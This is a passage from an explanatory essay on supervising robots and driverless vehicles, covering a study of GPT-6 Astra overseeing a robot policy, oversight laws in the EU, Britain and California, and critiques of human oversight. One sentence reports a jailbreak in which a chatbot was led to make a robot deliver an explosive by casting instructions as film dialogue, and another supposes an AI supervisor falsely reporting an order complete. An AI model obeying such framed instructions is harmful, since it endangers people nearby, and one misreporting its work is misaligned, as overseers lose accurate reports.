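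It is also hard to write limits that account for context. Researchers quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) point out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The two movements may be nearly identical. The researchers argue for AI models that can judge context, and for checks at several stages of a robot's software instead of a single one at the end. But such models can be tricked. In one test, researchers got a chatbot to make a robot deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue.

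### GPT-6 Astra as a robot's supervisor

An AI model can also do part of the handler's job. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboHarness-Zero, software in which a vision-language model supervises a robot policy without retraining it. In the main test, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model, in 200 simulated kitchen scenes.

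The policy receives the whole instruction and normally controls the robot. About every eight seconds of movement, Astra checks images from three of the robot's cameras for progress on the current step. If the step has stalled or the robot is handling the wrong object, Astra first rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, Astra may write short programs to move the arm directly, then return control to the policy. It can intervene sooner if the robot drops an object or moves unsafely.

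In one scene, the robot had to pick a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board. Astra told the policy to use the green-handled peeler, but the policy delivered a knife. Astra then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task.

The policy succeeded in 115 of 200 scenes (57.5%) alone and in 141 (70.5%) with Astra, a gain of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.5). When the software repeated the original instruction every eight seconds without a supervising model, the policy succeeded in 113. With Astra, the policy succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone.

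| What went wrong without supervision | Scenes rescued |
|---|---|
| Wrong object or control | 6 of 20 |
| Step skipped, repeated or left unfinished | 5 of 9 |
| Physical failure in a task the policy sometimes completes | 22 of 40 |
| Physical failure in a task it had never been seen to complete | 2 of 10 |
| Unclear | 2 of 6 |

Astra rescued 11 of 29 scenes with decision failures and 24 of 50 with execution failures. This is surprising because the researchers built the system mainly to correct decisions. One explanation is that many execution failures needed only another attempt. Repeating the instruction, with no model involved, solved 17 of the 85 scenes.

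In 11 scenes, the policy succeeded alone but failed with Astra supervising, and Astra had intervened in all of them. In three, Astra's corrective grasp missed and the software kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In two, Astra's first takeover used up about half of the permitted movements. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. In one, the plan left out a necessary repair. In the other four, the policy had already gone wrong or the cause was unclear.

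Astra may not have caused all of these losses, some of which could be ordinary variation between runs. The policy also failed in the same 11 scenes when the software only repeated the instruction, and that version lost 19 of the original 115 successes.

Even so, losses matter more as policies improve. If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, then

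success rate with supervision = b × r + (1 − b) × s

Here r was 90.4% and s was 43.5%. At these rates, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time alone would drop to 88% under supervision. To break even, it would have to keep about 98% of its successes. A better policy might well lose fewer of its successes. When Astra supervised four other policies, which succeeded less often alone, they kept 58 of their 59 successes, and each policy's success rate rose by eight to ten percentage points.

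Astra's slow responses are a serious obstacle outside a simulation. Astra received 71 requests per task on average, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. A simulation can pause during these waits, but a pan on a real stove would keep heating. Astra is also too slow to prevent a collision, so a physical robot would still need a fast safety controller to limit both Astra's movements and the policy's.

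### What is left for a person

With Astra, the number of failed scenes fell from 85 to 59, so a handler who dealt with every failure would have 31% fewer. The remaining failures would probably take longer to handle, because Astra had already solved many of the easier ones. In 48 scenes the policy failed both alone and with Astra, although Astra had stepped in during 46 of them. The last obstacle was physical in 25 of the 48 and a wrong decision in 13. Advice alone would be little help with the physical obstacles, so a handler would need to control the arm herself or walk over to it.

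Someone also has to decide whether the job is done. In these tests, the simulator ended each run as soon as the task succeeded, so Astra never had to make that decision. In a warehouse, an AI supervisor might report that an order is complete when the soap is in the wrong tray.

Astra uses the robot's own cameras, so it would miss the tear on the underside of a bag just as the policy does. A handler who checks only the cases that a supervising model passes to her would not see those bags either. Part of her time is therefore better spent opening a random sample of unflagged orders.

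## What the law asks of handlers and who is blamed

The main rules in the EU, Britain and California mostly require that a suitably trained person can supervise the robot and stop it. None of them limits how many errors a handler may miss, and several do not apply yet. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in products such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
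| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Machinery with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |
| California DMV rules | Driverless vehicles | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts taking effect later |
| California's SB 1246 | Driverless vehicles | 1 July 2028 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | In stages, with full effect planned for late 2027 |

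### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
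- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

A stop button is usually easy to provide, but explaining a robot's limits to a handler is much harder when moving an object slightly can turn success into failure. The requirement on automation bias is even weaker, because a company could arguably comply by warning its handlers about the bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent it.

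Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and describes no test of whether handlers catch errors, though the word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring a company to show that they do. It requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face.

Article 14 will not apply directly to a warehouse arm or a robotaxi. The Act has two lists of product laws, and its full requirements apply only to high-risk AI in products covered by the first. Cars were always on the second list, and in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to it to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Surgical robots are medical devices, which stay on the first list, so Article 14 can still apply to them.

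The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets a company keep selling a model already on the market before the deadline, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a robot's policy would count as a significant change.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation is more concrete than Article 14 about mobile machines that work without constant human control. Where a supervisor is needed, she must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and position. The machine must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to step in. She may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position remotely, and only if she can see the area directly or on a screen. The machine must not run when the supervisory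 function is off.

This addresses silent failures more directly than a general duty to monitor, because the machine has to raise the alarm. But it depends on the machine recognising situations nobody foresaw, which is where failure detectors are least reliable. The regulation also requires machines whose behaviour develops through learning to stay within their defined task and movement space. A fence or a speed limit can enforce the movement space even when the machine doesn't recognise that a situation is unusual.

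### California's rules for remote handlers

California regulates the handlers of driverless vehicles in more detail. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must train and certify remote assistants, who must be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from emergency services. Remote assistants and remote drivers need a valid driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using handlers in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

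Companies must now report every time a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. They do not have to file such a report when a car stops, receives a wrong answer and drives on, as happened in Austin. A police officer who saw the violation could issue the company a notice of noncompliance, but the notice carries no specified penalty.

SB 1246, a state law signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. In the law's opening findings, the requirement to be in the country applies to anyone who gives vehicles remote input, because delays are longer from abroad, but the binding rule covers only remote drivers. An earlier version also covered remote assistants and required at least one handler for every three passenger vehicles.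 At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 handlers on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February, when it had about 70.

The final law drops the ratio and instead requires the company to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider network failure prevents it. This requirement better matches what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. If many vehicles fail at once, the company must tell emergency dispatchers where the vehicles are and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely.

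The fines are small compared with the cost of more staff. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, so three such vehicles would cost a company at most $30,000. Keeping one extra handler on duty around the clock at $20 an hour would cost about $175,000 a year. The DMV's new power to cut a company's fleet or its hours of operation is probably a stronger incentive.

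### Britain puts the duty on companies

The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It distinguishes between vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who sits in the car and may have to take over, and vehicles without one.

A user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If the car needs her to take over, it must alert her in a way she can perceive, give her enough time to respond, and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't. Once that time has passed, she is legally responsible for the driving again.

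For a vehicle without a user-in-charge, a licensed company is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

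### The proposed US federal standards

The United States has no comparable federal rules for handlers. On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for where handlers work, what qualifications they need, how much delay their connection may have and what companies must report. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. The announcement gave no maximum delay, and as of early December he does not appear to have introduced the bill.

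Two other federal bills cover parts of the problem. Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act, from January, would make companies report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to stop driverless vehicles from impeding emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

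Cities are considering their own rules. A revised bill would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours and set the number of vehicles per operator (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Minneapolis is considering paid safety monitors inside the cars (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). These monitors would face the same long stretches of inactivity as the operator in Tempe.

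Without a published text, the industry has little to object to in detail. Waymo's main defence is that its handlers advise the car and do not control it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* made a related argument against the early California bill. It objected that the bill treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike, despite their very different jobs, and set arbitrary requirements instead of performance standards.

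This is a fair criticism of rules on location and licences, since nobody has published evidence that either predicts how often a handler is wrong. But lawmakers can't set a performance standard without performance data, and the companies refused to tell Markey even how often their handlers step in. That makes it hard for them to argue that lawmakers should regulate results instead.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

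Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws of this kind protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies typically allow the software as long as a person can review or override it.

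Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies assume. They follow wrong recommendations, and when they override the software, they often make the decision worse. Requiring human oversight also does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. It lets the agency and the software's maker shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need approval to proceed.

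A judge using bail software has time to read a file, while a robot's handler may have only seconds, which makes Green's first point stronger. But a robot's mistakes are often easier to verify afterwards than a prediction about a defendant, so a company can test its handlers more directly.

Such a test need not be large. Suppose handlers miss a share m of a certain kind of error. The chance that they catch n planted errors in a row, if each is independent, is

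(1 − m)ⁿ

If handlers miss 10% of errors, their chance of catching every planted error falls below 5% once 29 are planted. A company whose handlers caught all 29 would therefore have reasonable evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. To show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to catch 299 in a row. The result would hold only for errors like the planted ones, but it would still be far more evidence than any of these laws requires.

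### What a handler adds anyway

Someone can accept Green's evidence and still support using handlers. In the earlier warehouse example, a handler who noticed only 30% of silent failures still stopped 6% of all the arm's errors, and nobody else would have stopped those. Handlers also know things that the designers did not build into the robot. They may know that a customer would prefer a late order to a soapy one, or that the man waving at a robotaxi is directing traffic.

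She can also refuse. A robot that has misunderstood its instructions will carry on unless someone has the power to stop it, and a frightened bystander needs a person to appeal to. After an accident, a handler can call an ambulance, talk to the police and explain what happened. She can do all of this without being good at spotting rare errors on a screen.

This reply seems right about the value of handlers, but it does not answer Green's objection to using them as a reason to approve a system. A regulator could require a handler and still judge the robot as if the handler caught no silent failures, until the company had measured how many she catches. This caution could delay a robot that is safer than the workers or drivers it would replace, but a company with such a robot should be able to make its case for approval without relying on the handler.

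The idea of a responsible person is the weakest part of the reply. Stanford Law School argues that oversight needs enough information, time, training and authority. A nominal supervisor who cannot intervene in practice can still be blamed, even though the school argues that she offers little protection.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

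One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, which were real, but the operators made them with misleading information from a system other people had designed.

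### Who was charged after the Tempe crash

In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime over its fatal crash in Tempe. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the vehicle's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No Uber manager or engineer faced charges. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

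But Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

The other half of Elish's argument fits this case much better. Uber's managers and engineers had removed several safeguards, including the second operator and the Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB criticised both Uber's supervision and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, yet only the person in the driver's seat got a criminal record. One likely reason is that gross carelessness is easier to prove against one person, from a few seconds of video, than against a company where many people made the decisions over months.

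If a child had been hurt, a handler like the one in Austin would be a clearer example of Elish's argument, because that handler controlled only the answer to one question. To judge such a person fairly, investigators would need a record of what the software had detected and what it had shown the handler. Stanford Law School recommends that companies keep such records, including the sensor data, the proposed action and the human intervention. In Tempe, the camera recorded the operator's eyes, which made her failure much easier to establish than the failures of the people who had designed her job.
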